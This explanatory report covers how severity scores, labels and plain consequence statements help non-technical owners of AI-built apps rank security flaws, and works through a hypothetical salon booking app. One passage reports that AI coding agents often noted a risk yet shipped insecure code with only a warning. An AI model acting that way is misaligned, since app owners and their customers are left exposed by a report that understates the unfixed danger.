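# Telling non-technical app owners how serious a security flaw is: severity ratings and plain statements of consequence

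## App owners who cannot read code, and what a security scan tells them

AI app builders are online services that turn a plain-language description into a working web application. The user types what the app should do, tries the result, asks for changes and presses a button to publish it. People call this *vibe coding*, a term that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy introduced in February 2025. Lovable, one of the best-known builders, reported more than eight million users and over 100,000 new apps a day in early 2026, according to *Understanding the (In)Security of Vibe-Coded Applications* (Deng, Fan and Meng, 2026). Some users are professional developers, but others have never programmed. Jha, Anand and colleagues (2026) point out in *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* that users without programming experience may have trouble spotting the flaws in apps they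 made.

An *app owner* here is the person responsible for a live app who cannot read or check its code. The owner learns of a *finding*, meaning one security flaw, from a written report by a scanner, an outside researcher or an AI assistant. The report may rate the flaw with a number or with a *severity label* such as "critical" or "medium". The number comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard that grades technical severity from 0 to 10. The report may also give a *consequence statement*, a sentence that describes who could do what to whose data, money or service. The owner then has to decide what to fix first, and the question is which kind of message leads to a better decision.

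These owners know that AI-written code has weaknesses. In *From Prompting to Verification*, Fawzy, Tahir and Blincoe (2026) surveyed 162 vibe coders, split equally among non-developers, novices and professionals. All three groups held similar views of the code, seeing it as useful but flawed, but they differed in how often they checked it. About 45% of the professionals said they always check the code before using it, while only non-developers reported never checking. These answers are self-reported, and respondents did not always classify themselves consistently. Of the 96 whom the researchers could match to an earlier answer, 25 had put themselves in a different group four weeks before. A non-developer who receives a finding therefore probably half expected one, but she lacks a way to tell a serious flaw from a trivial one.

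### The parts of an app

The owner of a hypothetical hair salon with 1,200 customers described a booking app to a builder, and the builder made it for her. The app has a handful of parts, but nobody ever showed them to her.

The *page* is what customers see, and it runs in their browsers. The *database* holds the salon's records in tables, one for customers and another for bookings. The *login* identifies the user. *Access rules* set which rows of a table that user may read or change. *Keys* are long strings of characters that one program sends to another to get access. *Packages* are code that other people wrote and the builder reuses, for example to add a calendar without writing one from scratch. Some packages run in the live app, and others are used only to build it.

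The owner may not know that the app has a database table to protect. Supabase, which supplies the database for many Lovable apps, writes on its customer page that Lovable's users never ask for a database. They describe an idea, and Lovable decides what the app needs and builds the tables.

A missing access rule can let a stranger read the whole customer table. Highload's *Темний бік вайб-кодування*, a Ukrainian account of the problem, explains that popular builders produce pages that send their requests straight to the database, with a key in the page's code. Every visitor's browser downloads that code, so any visitor can copy the key and send the database his own request for all rows in the customer table. If a rule says that customers may see only their own row, a stranger gets back an empty list. If there is no rule, he gets 1,200 names without guessing a password or breaking anything.

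Supabase intends the visible key to be public, and with the rules in place it does little more than identify the project, so the key is not the flaw, even though it looks like one.

A safe app and an unsafe one look identical to the owner, and bookings come in either way. Deng and colleagues traced more than half of the flaws they studied to requirements that nobody had spelled out. When such a requirement is missing, users often see no difference.

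### How common the flaws are

To measure this, Deng and colleagues searched GitHub, the public code-sharing site, for traces that Lovable and the coding agent Claude Code leave in the projects they produce. They kept 9,041 projects in which AI had written at least 90% of the code. Of these, 984 were web apps live on the internet, and they picked 200 at random. AI agents audited each app four times, using two agents and two sets of security instructions.

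The audits produced 11,150 raw reports. Merging duplicates left 2,125 candidate flaws. A checking agent then traced each one through the code and tried a harmless probe on the live app, which cut the number to 1,287. Two of the researchers reviewed every remaining candidate and kept it only if both judged that an attacker could exploit it. That left 1,186 flaws in 182 of the 200 apps (91.0%). The researchers rated about two-thirds of these flaws critical or high. The typical vulnerable app had six flaws. The largest group was broken access control, meaning missing or incomplete checks on who may see or do what, and it affected 64% of the apps.

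Deng and colleagues discarded 939 of the 2,125 candidate reports (44%) because they failed the checks. A single audit listed about 14 items per app on average (some perhaps duplicates), compared with roughly six confirmed flaws. An owner who asks an AI assistant to audit her app has no pair of security experts to check the list, so she may well get false alarms along with the real flaws.

The 91% figure comes from public code and two tools, and private apps could be better or worse. Deng and colleagues also chose apps by how much of the code AI had written, not by who owned them, so some of the 182 surely belong to people who can program.

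Better models have not solved the problem. The same researchers recreated the conditions that had produced 70 of the flaws and reran the tasks with AI agents in eight different set-ups. The flaw came back in 434 of 1,680 runs, and the strongest model did no better than the mid-range one. In 90 of those 434 runs, the agent noted the risk in its log but still shipped the insecure code, often with a warning or recommendation instead of a fix. When a warning is the app's only protection, it helps only if the owner understands it.

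### Doors that were open

An outsider can sometimes turn a security flaw into a data leak within minutes. Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, had such a flaw. Its founder said publicly that he had not written a single line of the code. *Hacking Moltbook* describes how researchers from the security company Wiz browsed the site in January 2026 as ordinary visitors would, and within minutes found the database key in the page's code. No access rules protected the database, so they could read 1.5 million login tokens, 35,000 email addresses and 4,060 private conversations, some of which contained keys to other services. An attacker could have used the tokens to pose as any agent on the site.

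Moltbook's team secured the most sensitive tables less than two hours after Wiz contacted them, but strangers could still rewrite any post, which the researchers proved by editing one. The full repair took four rounds of fixes and a little over three hours. An owner who knew only that she had a "high severity database issue" might have stopped after the first round, thinking the problem was fixed.

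Researchers at Red Access, an Israeli security firm, searched Google and Bing for apps on the builders' own web domains, according to PPC Land's *vibe coded apps are exposing corporate and personal data*. They found more than 380,000 publicly reachable items. The Hacker News (2026) reports that roughly 5,000 of these looked corporate, and that more than 2,000 of those held sensitive data. Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026) puts the number with sensitive data at about 5,000. The lower figure is safer to use because it agrees with TechTarget's report that 40% of the 5,000 corporate apps contained sensitive data.

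The builders objected that a public app is not a breach, and Base44 told Axios that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. The objection is fair, as Red Access's own examples show. A hospital app with summaries of conversations between doctors and patients and a couple's holiday plan for Belgium were both open to anyone, but the hospital app's exposure is more serious. The severity depends on whose information is exposed and what a stranger could do with it, which the owner often knows best. The owner also has to act, because Lovable's position is that an app's creator is ultimately responsible for its configuration, according to Futurism's *Vibe Coded Apps Are Spilling Users' Personal Information*.

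The closest match to the salon's case is a November 2026 analysis by Crissy Field, a security firm in Hamburg. Cybernews' *Apps built on Lovable AI expose passport details and 200,000 chat messages* reports that the firm's researchers tested 34,545 Lovable apps that store their data with Supabase, using only the access each site gives every visitor, without logging in. They could retrieve database records from 24,664 of the apps (71%). That figure overstates the problem because some records, such as a salon's price list, are meant to be public. A better but still rough measure is the 7,403 apps (about 21%) whose records included email addresses. Restaurants and event organisers had exposed tens of thousands of orders and tickets, with phone numbers and payment information. KIberblick's *Lovable-Apps* (2026) adds that the projects came from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, so the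 count covers only apps in that archive. Lovable responded that the problem reflects how Supabase users more widely set up their databases.

### Five findings for one salon

Suppose the salon owner runs a scan and five findings come back:

- (A) Anyone can read the customer table without logging in.
- (B) A logged-in customer can change other customers' bookings.
- (C) Anyone can take the site offline by sending it repeated requests.
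- (D) The site does not send a certain security header, a short instruction that tells browsers to refuse some risky behaviour.
- (E) A package has a flaw that the scanner rates critical, but the builder uses the package only while assembling the app, and it never runs in the live one.

A real scan may not put things this plainly. Here is finding A in three forms:

| Form | What the owner reads |
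|---|---|
| Score | CVSS 7.5 |
| Severity label | High: row-level security disabled on table "customers" |
| Consequence statement | Anyone on the internet can read the names, phone numbers and appointments of your 1,200 customers without logging in. |

The score, the word "high" and the consequence statement can all be accurate at once. The score places the flaw three-quarters of the way up a scale the owner has probably never used. "High" is easier to understand, but finding E in the same list is rated "critical". The consequence statement is about her customers, and she can picture them calling. But from that statement alone, she can't judge how likely anyone is to look or whether A should come before B.

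To judge whether a message helped her, we need to compare her choice with a *reference order*. This is the order in which informed experts would rank the findings for one particular app, along with their reasons. For the salon, a sensible reference order is A, B, C, D, E.

A comes first because an attacker needs nothing to exploit it, it affects all 1,200 customers, and fixing the flaw can't recover a list that someone has already copied. B has a *precondition*, something the attacker must have or do first. Here it is an account, which is easy to get if anyone can sign up. A Saturday of scrambled appointments would hurt, but the owner would notice and could restore them if she had a backup. C would lose her some hours of bookings but expose nobody. D does no damage by itself, since the header would only make some other attack less effective. E goes last despite its label because visitors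 never interact with the package.

Experts could disagree with parts of this ranking, and the right order depends on the app. Wiz argues in its account of Moltbook that the power to change content is a far greater risk than exposure alone, which might well put B above A. But thousands of AI agents read Moltbook's posts, whereas a salon's bookings go into a diary. The salon owner mostly needs to get A and B to the top. Swapping D and E does almost no harm, but if she starts with E, her customers' phone numbers stay exposed while she works on it.

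### Worry is not the same as good judgement

A warning can worry people more without helping them tell which findings are more serious. In an invented example, a researcher shows app owners findings A and D and asks how worried each one makes them, from 0 to 10. The answers average 5 for A and 4 for D with severity labels, 9 and 8 with more dramatic wording, and 8 and 2 with a sober statement of the consequences.

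*Overall alarm* is how worried a message makes people about all findings, serious or minor. Averaged over the two findings, it is 4.5 with the labels, 5 with the sober wording and 8.5 with the dramatic wording. *Discrimination* is how much more a message makes people worry about serious findings than about minor ones. The gap is one point with either the labels or the dramatic wording, and six points with the sober wording. The dramatic wording makes people more worried about both findings without improving any decision. Yet a researcher who had asked only about finding A would have concluded that the dramatic wording worked best, because it scores 9 on that finding and the sober wording scores 8.

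Bad messages can lead to *panic*, a reaction out of proportion to the finding. Taking the booking page down for an hour would be panic over D, though reasonable over A. Bad messages can also lead to *dismissal*, where the owner leaves a serious finding alone because she doesn't believe it, doesn't understand it or thinks it has nothing to do with her. For example, she reads "row-level security disabled", sees that bookings are still coming in, and closes the tab. The same owner can do both in one afternoon, paying a developer to replace the critical package at once while leaving the customer table open.

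## What CVSS scores and severity labels say, and what they leave out

The salon owner paid to replace the "critical" package because she was working through her scanner's list from the top. The package, Finding E, was listed first, and the open customer table was further down. Simple arithmetic shows how a correctly calculated CVSS score can put a harmless package above 1,200 exposed phone numbers.

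CVSS belongs to FIRST, a US non-profit that supports teams that respond to computer security incidents. Version 4.0 has been current since November 2023, but *Conflicting Scores, Confusing Signals* (Koscinski, Nelson and colleagues, 2025) reports that version 3 remained the most widely used. Version 3.1 has a formula that anyone with a calculator can follow.

### Eight answers and a formula

To score a flaw, a rater answers eight questions, which FIRST calls the *base metrics*. Seven of the answers have a weight. The eighth, Scope, determines which version of the formula applies and can also change the weight for the access an attacker needs.

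| Question | Answers and weights in v3.1 |
|---|---|
| From where can an attacker reach the flaw? (Attack Vector) | Across the internet 0.85; from a neighbouring network 0.62; on the machine itself 0.55; only by touching it 0.2 |
| Does success depend on conditions the attacker can't control? (Attack Complexity) | No 0.77; yes 0.44 |
| What access must the attacker already have? (Privileges Required) | None 0.85; an ordinary account 0.62 (0.68 if the answer on Scope is "yes"); an administrator's account 0.27 (0.5 if the answer on Scope is "yes") |
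| Must somebody else do something first, such as click a link? (User Interaction) | No 0.85; yes 0.62 |
| Does the damage cross into a system under separate control? (Scope) | No or yes; "yes" brings in a steeper formula |
| How much restricted information leaks? (Confidentiality) | A total or serious loss 0.56; a limited one 0.22; none 0 |
| How much can the attacker alter? (Integrity) | The same three weights |
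| How much of the service can the attacker shut down? (Availability) | The same three weights |

The first four answers describe how easy the attack is. The formula multiplies their weights together and then by 8.22. For finding A, where anyone can read the customer table, the attacker comes in over the internet and needs no luck, no account and no help:

8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.85 × 0.85 = 3.887

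The last three answers describe the loss. The formula subtracts each weight from 1, multiplies the three remainders and subtracts the product from 1. In finding A the attacker can read everything in the table but can't alter it or shut anything down, so only the first weight counts:

1 − (1 − 0.56) × (1 − 0) × (1 − 0) = 0.56

The formula multiplies this by 6.42, which gives 3.595. The two parts add up to 7.482, which FIRST rounds up to the next tenth, so finding A scores 7.5.

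A score of 0 has the severity label "none", 0.1 to 3.9 is low, 4.0 to 6.9 is medium, 7.0 to 8.9 is high, and 9.0 to 10.0 is critical. FIRST makes the labels optional, but it requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish the eight answers, in a string of abbreviations called the *vector*.

A FIRST committee set the weights by judgment rather than by measuring harm. It answered the questions for real flaws and decided which severity band each one belonged in. Then it worked with the accounting firm Deloitte & Touche to adjust the formula until the scores roughly matched those decisions. The committee accepted errors of up to half a point, so a flaw it considered high can score anywhere from 6.6 to 9.3. The eight questions allow 2,592 sets of answers, but there are only 101 possible scores, so some flaws that have little in common are bound to get the same score.

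### The salon's findings in CVSS order

Finding C, where anyone can take the site offline, has the same first four answers as A. It also scores 7.5, because its loss of availability has the same weight, 0.56, as A's loss of confidentiality.

Exploiting Finding B requires a customer account, which lowers one weight from 0.85 to 0.62 and the first part of the sum from 3.887 to 2.835. Altering other people's bookings is a high integrity loss, so the second part is 3.595 again. The total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

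Suppose E, the package that never runs in the live app, has a published score of 9.8. The formula gives that number when an attacker can get in over the internet without an account and all three losses are high. The loss term is 1 − 0.44 × 0.44 × 0.44, or about 0.915. Multiplying it by 6.42 gives 5.873, and adding 3.887 gives 9.760, which rounds to 9.8.

D, the missing browser instruction, causes no loss by itself. The formula returns zero whenever the loss is zero, so D in effect has no score.

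| CVSS order | Finding | Score | Label | Place in the reference order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | E: flaw in a package the live app never runs | 9.8 | Critical | 5 |
| 2 (tied) | A: anyone can read the customer table | 7.5 | High | 1 |
| 2 (tied) | C: anyone can take the site offline | 7.5 | High | 3 |
| 4 | B: a customer can change others' bookings | 6.5 | Medium | 2 |
| 5 | D: missing browser instruction | 0.0 | None | 4 |

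The leak and the outage get the same score because confidentiality, integrity and availability have the same weights. Replacing one kind of loss with another of the same level never changes the score. Availability loss is also rated high whenever an attacker can block all access, whether the site recovers when the attack stops or stays down afterwards.

E is at the top because FIRST has package maintainers score the reasonable worst case across every place their code might run, since they can't know who uses it or how. That is a sensible precaution for a package used in thousands of live apps. The 9.8 may be correct for the package, but it is useless to a salon whose live app never uses that package.

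The formula also does not account for the size or nature of the business. FIRST lists the number of customers, the money lost in a breach, and danger to life or property among the factors "outside the scope of CVSS". Finding A would score 7.5 for a salon with 12 customers or one with 1,200. An open table of HIV test results at a clinic would also score 7.5, because "high" is the strongest answer available.

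The score also does not measure how likely an attack is. Raters must assume that the attacker has already found the flaw. A separate system, EPSS, estimates that likelihood for flaws in public catalogues. INCIBE-CERT's *Measuring the severity of vulnerabilities*, from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, warns that CVSS measures severity and must not be the only tool for assessing risk.

### Adjusting the score to one app

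CVSS addresses much of this with its *environmental metrics*, a second set of answers about the place where the software runs. In v3.1 the user can state how much each kind of loss would matter. For example, the confidentiality weight goes up by half if a leak would be catastrophic for the organisation or its customers, stays the same if the harm would be serious, and is halved if the harm would be limited. The user can also override any of the original eight answers.

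Suppose somebody did this for the salon. If a leak of the customer table would be catastrophic, A's loss weight becomes 0.84 and its score rises to 9.3. If an outage would do only limited harm, C drops to 5.7. B stays at 6.5. E falls to zero, because a package that never runs in the live app can't leak, alter or shut down anything there. The order is then A, B, C, with D and E tied at zero, which matches the reference order except for the tie. If the owner called the leak serious rather than catastrophic, A would stay at 7.5 and still come first.

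So CVSS can get the salon's list right, but only if somebody supplies the extra answers, and FIRST leaves that to whoever runs the software. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System version 4.0 Consumer Implementation Guide* is written for organisations with their own processes and tools. For the answers about current attacks, FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System* (2023), the v4.0 specification, recommends using several sources of threat intelligence and applying them automatically, but a hair salon has no such sources, processes or tools.

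The owner is better placed than any scanner to judge that losing an afternoon of bookings would hurt less than losing the trust of 1,200 people. But to include that in the score, she would have to find out that a "confidentiality requirement" exists, open a CVSS calculator and enter it alongside the eight original answers. She couldn't correct E at all, because nobody told her when the package runs, though the builder knows and a scanner could detect it.

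Professionals often skip this step too. When Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2024) surveyed 196 CVSS users for *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, only 55% used the optional scores at work, though about 70% would have liked to adapt the base score with at least one of them.

### What version 4.0 changed

Version 4.0 replaced the formula. FIRST's *CVSS v4.0 User Guide* (2023) explains that the new scores are based on experts' comparisons of flaws. The arithmetic above therefore doesn't apply to version 4.0, and the same flaw can have a different score in each version.

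The questions also changed. Scope is gone, and raters now record damage to the flawed system separately from damage to other systems. A new question covers circumstances an attack depends on, such as winning a race between two operations. The question about other people's involvement now distinguishes a victim who only visits a page from one who must act deliberately.

FIRST also wants each score's name to show what went into it. CVSS-B uses only the base answers, while CVSS-BTE adds current threats and the user's environment. A specialist who sees "CVSS-B 7.5" can tell that nobody has adapted the score to the app in question, but an owner would have to look up the abbreviation.

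Missing answers matter more in v4.0 than in v3.1 because the default changed. If nobody states how much a loss would matter, v3.1 treats it as serious and v4.0 treats it as catastrophic. The salon's v4.0 score for finding C would therefore be calculated as if an outage were catastrophic, unless someone entered a lower value.

The v4.0 specification also advises that needing an account generally doesn't count as a privilege requirement if attackers can create one themselves as part of the attack. Anyone can sign up at the salon, so a rater could reasonably answer "none" for the privileges finding B requires. That would raise B's v3.1 score from 6.5 to 7.5. Reading every customer's details, changing their appointments and knocking the site offline would then all have the same score.

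### How far trained raters disagree

That single judgement moved a finding from medium to high. Finding A's score is just as sensitive to the rater's judgement. One rater might decide that names and phone numbers are a limited loss, since the attacker gets no passwords or card numbers, and score A at 5.3, which is medium. Another might decide that the damage crosses into a separate system, because the database belongs to a different company, and score it at 8.6. FIRST rules out the second reading in v3.1, where a database that serves a single application counts as part of that application, but the rater would have to know the rule.

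Similar flaws can receive different scores. Deng and colleagues cite CVE-2025-48757, a catalogued flaw in which weak access rules on sites that Lovable generated let strangers access user data without logging in. It is close to finding A, but it scores 9.3 and A scores 7.5. Under the v3.1 formula, A would also score 9.3 if the rater answered "yes" to Scope and added a limited power to alter data. An owner who compared her 7.5 with the published 9.3 might conclude that her problem was milder, when the difference could come from how the rater answered two questions.

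Wunder and colleagues tested how often such differences occur. Their participants, who had used CVSS for 6.5 years on average, each rated four real flaws from written descriptions, using one of two randomly assigned sets. One participant wrote that if you ask 10 people about Scope "you get 10 coin tosses". For each of the five flaws where the researchers compared Scope answers, about 60% of participants answered "no" and 40% "yes".

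Participants had similar trouble with User Interaction. In one of the flaws, an attacker plants code in a web page that runs in every visitor's browser. FIRST's examples count the visit as user interaction, but only 58% of the participants did. For a flaw otherwise like finding A, requiring user interaction lowers the score from 7.5 (high) to 6.5 (medium).

Nine months later, 59 of the participants rated two of the flaws again, though the flaws had not changed. Sixty-eight percent of them put at least one flaw in a different severity band than before. Of the 118 repeated ratings, 51 (43%) changed band.

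These results probably overstate everyday disagreement, because the researchers chose flaws and questions that experienced raters said caused arguments. The participants also worked alone, whereas 55% said colleagues always or often review their scores at work. Still, the flaws included the three types at the top of a 2022 list of the most dangerous software weaknesses.

Raters had particular difficulty with missing protections like finding D. One test case was a website that failed to send an instruction that makes a certain attack harder. Under the specification, a missing protection that causes no damage should score zero. Only 7.1% of the raters labelled it "none", and their ratings varied more than for any other case. Of the 27 people who rated it twice, 15 chose a different severity band the second time. One participant entered "physical", as if the attacker had to touch the machine,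 to force the score down to low. So D might well be reported to the salon owner as "medium", the same as B.

The free-text comments help explain the disagreement. Participants complained 67 times that they lacked the context to judge the three kinds of loss, but only 20 times that they lacked it for Attack Vector, User Interaction and Scope combined. One expert in an earlier round wrote that it was "unclear which exact data gets endangered". The salon owner, who doesn't fill in the form, could answer that in a few words.

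Security training seems to help people score flaws accurately. Wunder and colleagues describe an experiment by Allodi and colleagues (2020) in which 73 people rated 30 flaws. Computer science students were less accurate than security students and security professionals, though scores in the two better groups still varied widely. Accuracy also rose with work experience, but Wunder and colleagues found no such effect for years spent using CVSS in their own study. Their participants did better if they consulted the official documents while scoring, but about 30% had never read them. If people who study computing struggle to score a flaw correctly, an owner who can't read code has little chance of noticing a bad score.

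### Scoring systems that disagree with each other

If the owner tries a second tool, it may rank the same flaws in a different order. Koscinski and colleagues assessed 600 flaws from four months of Microsoft's monthly security updates with four systems: CVSS, EPSS, the Exploitability Index and the Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization (SSVC). The Exploitability Index uses machine learning to estimate whether attackers will exploit a flaw. SSVC is a series of questions that leads to an instruction. In the version from the US cybersecurity agency CISA, the instructions range from "Track" (no action for now) to "Act" (repair as soon as possible).

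The four systems' ratings agreed very little, and the systems ranked different flaws as most urgent. Some disagreement is expected because CVSS grades the damage an attack could do, while EPSS estimates how likely an attack is in the next 30 days, and attackers may ignore a dangerous flaw. Low agreement doesn't prove that any of the four is wrong. But an owner who gets "9.1" from one tool and "low priority" from another can't tell whether the tools are measuring different things or giving conflicting ratings of the same thing.

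The study also has limits for someone in her position. Microsoft's flaws are in public catalogues and professionals have described them in detail, but the salon's missing access rule exists in only one app and isn't in any catalogue.

### When most findings are "high"

Severity labels help an owner choose among findings only if the labels differ. In Deng and colleagues' sample of AI-built apps, 65.77% of the flaws were rated critical or high, which is roughly four per vulnerable app.

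Suppose an owner has six findings, four labelled "high" and two "medium". Of the 15 possible pairs, the labels rank only the eight that contain one high finding and one medium. Six of the other seven pairs are between high findings, where a wrong choice is likely to do the most harm. If she has time for only one repair, she can't use the labels to choose among the four high findings.

The labels may still be accurate, and perhaps two-thirds of those flaws were serious. But an owner who sees four flaws labeled "high" can't tell from the labels which to fix first, and may reasonably start with whichever repair looks easiest.

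Choosing a different word wouldn't fix this, because four or five labels can't separate a long list of findings unless the findings happen to spread evenly across them. Wunder and colleagues mention an analysis by Gallon (2011) of flaws rated under version 2 of CVSS, in which most scores were medium, making priorities hard to set. Koscinski and colleagues also found large numbers of flaws crowded into a few categories in their Microsoft data.

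### Why ratings are worth keeping

Despite these faults, scores are useful because software can act on them directly. A builder could refuse to publish any app with a finding above 9.0, or hide findings below 4.0 until the owner asks to see them, and it could apply these rules automatically to 100,000 new apps a day. To apply similar rules to free text, a person or an AI model would first have to interpret every sentence, and would make some mistakes.

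CVSS also uses the same scale for every product, so a freelancer hired by the salon owner can read "CVSS 7.5" and the vector without knowing anything about hairdressing. Some participants in Wunder and colleagues' survey valued CVSS because it let them explain severity clearly to customers. Koscinski and colleagues found that CVSS tended to give higher scores to the flaws that attackers were later confirmed to have used.

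A score is harder to exaggerate than a sentence. A company that sells repairs could describe the salon's missing browser instruction as "an open invitation to criminals", and the owner would have no way to check. To give the same finding 9.8, the company would have to publish a vector claiming that strangers could read and alter everything and shut the whole site down. Any security specialist could see that this was false. People can still enter false answers, as the participant who chose "physical" to get a lower score did, but the vector records those answers for others to check. This protection works only if the vector is published with the score, since a company can call a flaw "critical" without giving any reasons.

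People who use CVSS every day seem to value it while recognizing its flaws. At least three-quarters of Wunder and colleagues' participants found it useful, and an overwhelming majority agreed that different raters give different scores. One participant called it a "veneer of objectivity" and elsewhere compared it to democracy, the worst system apart from all the others. Another wrote, "While I like CVSS for the questions it asks, I dislike the scoring."

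The salon's findings bear out that last remark. A and C have the same score, but their vectors differ:

- A: CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/**C:H**/I:N/**A:N**
- C: CVSS:3.1/AV:N/AC:L/PR:N/UI:N/S:U/**C:N**/I:N/**A:H**

The first vector means that anyone on the internet can read restricted data without an account or anyone's help. The second means that the same person can shut the service down but can't read anything. The raters recorded this difference between a leak and an outage, but the single score calculated from their answers doesn't show it. To make A's vector useful to the owner, someone still has to add that the data are the names, phone numbers and appointments of her 1,200 customers.

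## How non-experts rank harms described in plain words

The salon owner could still rank the findings in the wrong order if she had a plain sentence with those details for each one but no scores or labels. Psychologists at Texas Tech University have studied whether people without security training can tell serious harms from minor ones by description alone, though they asked students rather than app owners.

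### Fifty harms on a seven-point scale

In *Non-Experts’ Perceptions Regarding the Severity of Different Cyber-Attack Consequences*, Lodinger, Jones and colleagues (2022) had students rate 50 things an attacker might do, from 1 ("not severe") to 7 ("severe"). Of the 201 students who took part for course credit, the researchers dropped 32 who didn't finish and two who gave the same answer to every question. The remaining 167 averaged about 21 years old. None had worked in computer security or privacy, or taken a college course in it.

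Every item began with "The cyber-attacker" and continued in everyday language about what happened to "you". The students saw no scores or severity labels, and the instructions told them to assume the worst possible outcome each time. These are some of the results:

| What the attacker did | Mean rating |
|---|---|
| Took control of one of your financial accounts | 6.47 |
| Kept you from using your computer until you pay a ransom | 6.20 |
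| Acted on a website as if they were you | 5.82 |
| Accessed your information stored on a website | 5.64 |
| Modified your information stored on a website | 5.36 |
| Deleted your information stored on a website | 4.90 |
| Shut down a website you were using | 4.51 |
| Changed the appearance of a website | 4.27 |

The students rated losing control of a financial account as the worst of the 50 items, significantly worse than the ransom, which came second. They also rated having their information accessed as significantly worse than having it deleted. Most of the harms near the bottom were nuisances, such as a slow connection or an overflowing inbox.

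CVSS gave findings A (the open customer table) and C (the outage) the same score. The students' average ratings for the closest matches on their list were 1.13 points apart, with the leak first. The closest match to finding B, where a customer can change other people's bookings, was modified information, which fell between them at 5.36. The students' averages therefore give the order A, B, C, which matches the reference order.

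That result is weaker than it looks because the gap between A and B is only 0.28 points, and Lodinger and colleagues didn't test whether chance could explain it. They also collected no expert ratings, so it's unknown how well the students' whole list would match an expert's.

Individual students' ratings also varied widely, with a standard deviation of 1.54 for the leak and 1.78 for the outage. If each student's two ratings were unrelated and roughly bell-shaped, nearly a third of the students would have considered the outage worse than the leak. The true share is probably smaller, since people who rate one harm highly tend to rate the others highly too. Even so, the salon owner could easily be among the minority who consider an outage worse.

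Findings D and E don't match anything on the list. But an accurate description of E would have to mention that the package never runs in the live app, and few owners would then rank it first.

### Almost everything is above the middle

All 50 averages are above 4, the midpoint of the scale. Only 2.2 points separate the highest from the lowest, and 33 of the 50 fall between 5 and 6. People found the harms alarming overall but distinguished only modestly between them. An owner who feels that every finding is a 5 or a 6 is in much the same position as one whose scanner labels them all "high".

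The instruction to assume the worst probably explains part of this. "Your information stored in an Internet site" could mean a preferred haircut or a medical file, and students told to assume the worst will think of the medical file. The salon owner, however, knows what her table contains. Naming the data might spread the ratings out more, but these students were not shown a sentence that named it.

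Some students may also have been guessing. On average, the students rated "changed a device's serial number" at 5.13, higher than the deletion of their own information, though it's hard to see how a new serial number would hurt anyone more than lost records would. They rated a computer crash at 5.66, almost the same as a stranger accessing their information. The wording is plain, but it describes an event and readers have to work out the harm themselves.

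People often don't get from a security event to the harm it could cause. For a survey in his doctoral thesis, *On The Adoption of End-User IT Security Measures*, Harbach (2014) asked students and online workers what could go wrong when they used the internet and what the consequences would be. They named 1,277 consequences, but gave another 576 answers that weren't consequences. For example, when asked about the consequence of a hacked account, they frequently answered that the account would be hacked. An app owner who reads "row-level security disabled" also has to work out what harm could follow, and she may not even understand the event.

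In Harbach's study, 69% of participants mentioned a financial loss and 21% mentioned a loss of privacy. This fits the Texas students' top rating for the financial account. But Harbach's scenarios included online banking, shopping and sharing a ride with a stranger, so participants were bound to mention money and physical safety.

Technical categories hide even the differences that people see. Lodinger and colleagues sorted their 50 items into the six attack types of STRIDE, a scheme security professionals use to list threats. The averages for these types ranged only from 5.22 to 5.67, yet tampering alone includes both the website with a changed appearance (4.27) and the theft of a username and password (5.86). A scanner that reports only "broken access control" hides the same kind of difference.

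One of the paper's comparisons can't be used as evidence about break-ins, because the text and the appendix describe its two items differently. In the text, items 40 and 41 are an attacker logging in to the user's online account and computer, and the paper bases advice about wording on the difference between them. In the appendix, both items are the attacker preventing the user from logging in, which is a different harm. It is unclear which version the students read.

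### A larger survey with a similar order

The same laboratory had already asked similar questions about phishing, the use of email to trick people into giving away sensitive information. In *User Perceptions of Phishing Consequence Severity and Likelihood*, Foster, Jones and colleagues (2021) surveyed 1,649 psychology students and kept 914 after removing those who had skipped questions, given the same rating throughout or answered in very unusual patterns.

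The students again rated control of a financial account highest, at 6.68 out of 7. Access to information stored on a website averaged 6.01, modifying it 5.92 and deleting it 5.47. To guard against chance results, the researchers split the students into two random halves and relied only on differences that appeared in both. Access and modification were each rated higher than deletion in both halves, but didn't reliably differ from each other.

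So there is little evidence for putting A above B. The students' items didn't cover whether the attacker needed an account or whether anyone could undo the damage, which are two of the factors that put A first in the reference order.

The students gave their lowest rating, 3.87, to falling for a phishing email by clicking its link. Many of the other harms begin with that click, but the item doesn't include what happens next. Foster and colleagues suggest that people rate a consequence as more severe when it is concrete and has some context. However, the serial number item got a surprisingly high rating despite its vague description. An owner could therefore overestimate or underestimate a flaw when the message stops before the harm. For example, "Your database has no access rules" might sound as mild as "Your site doesn't send a security header", which is a minor flaw in the salon's case,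 but missing access rules can be much more serious.

The students also rated how likely each consequence was. All nine averages were between 2.61 and 3.24, below the midpoint. The students saw the harms as serious but not very likely, and their likelihood ratings were so close together that they would be little help in ranking the nine.

The two surveys agree on money and on access versus deletion, but both groups were students at one university, so the results don't show whether a 50-year-old salon owner would answer the same way.

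### What people notice first

People may judge severity well when asked and still not think of it unprompted. In *How do non experts think about cyber attack consequences?*, Jones, Lodinger and colleagues (2022) gave the same 50 consequences to 33 other students, who also had no security background. The students grouped the descriptions on screen by how similar they seemed, then labelled each group with what its members had in common.

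Two coders counted the themes in the 213 different labels. The thing under attack came up 122 times, the attacker's action 114 times, and the outcome for the victim only 17 times. Only five labels mentioned how much risk or harm was involved, with phrases such as "more serious" or "will not cause harm".

The students had to sort by similarity, so the low count doesn't mean they couldn't judge seriousness. But it suggests that people naturally understand a harm as "somebody does something to something". The salon owner might notice that A and B both involve the database before she thinks that both need fixing today. A sentence such as "anyone can read your customers' phone numbers" at least fits that pattern, because it names an action and what it affects.

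Jones and colleagues also make a more doubtful recommendation, that warnings describe outcomes for victims in general terms. Their participants described these outcomes in vague words, such as "inconvenient" and "negative results", and the researchers argue that readers may distrust a message that doesn't match how they think. They admit that the recommendation is counterintuitive, and they didn't test it. Participants may have been vague because they didn't know what the harm would be, and a vague warning wouldn't tell them.

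### Showing people the data at risk

Harbach and three colleagues tested making the harm as concrete as possible. When people installed an app on an Android phone at the time, a screen listed the permissions it wanted, such as access to contacts or files. Most users paid little attention to it. The researchers built a version that showed examples of the data the app could reach. If an app wanted access to stored files, the screen showed photos from the phone and warned that the app could delete them. For other permissions, it showed names from the contact list, recent calls or a map of the phone's current location.

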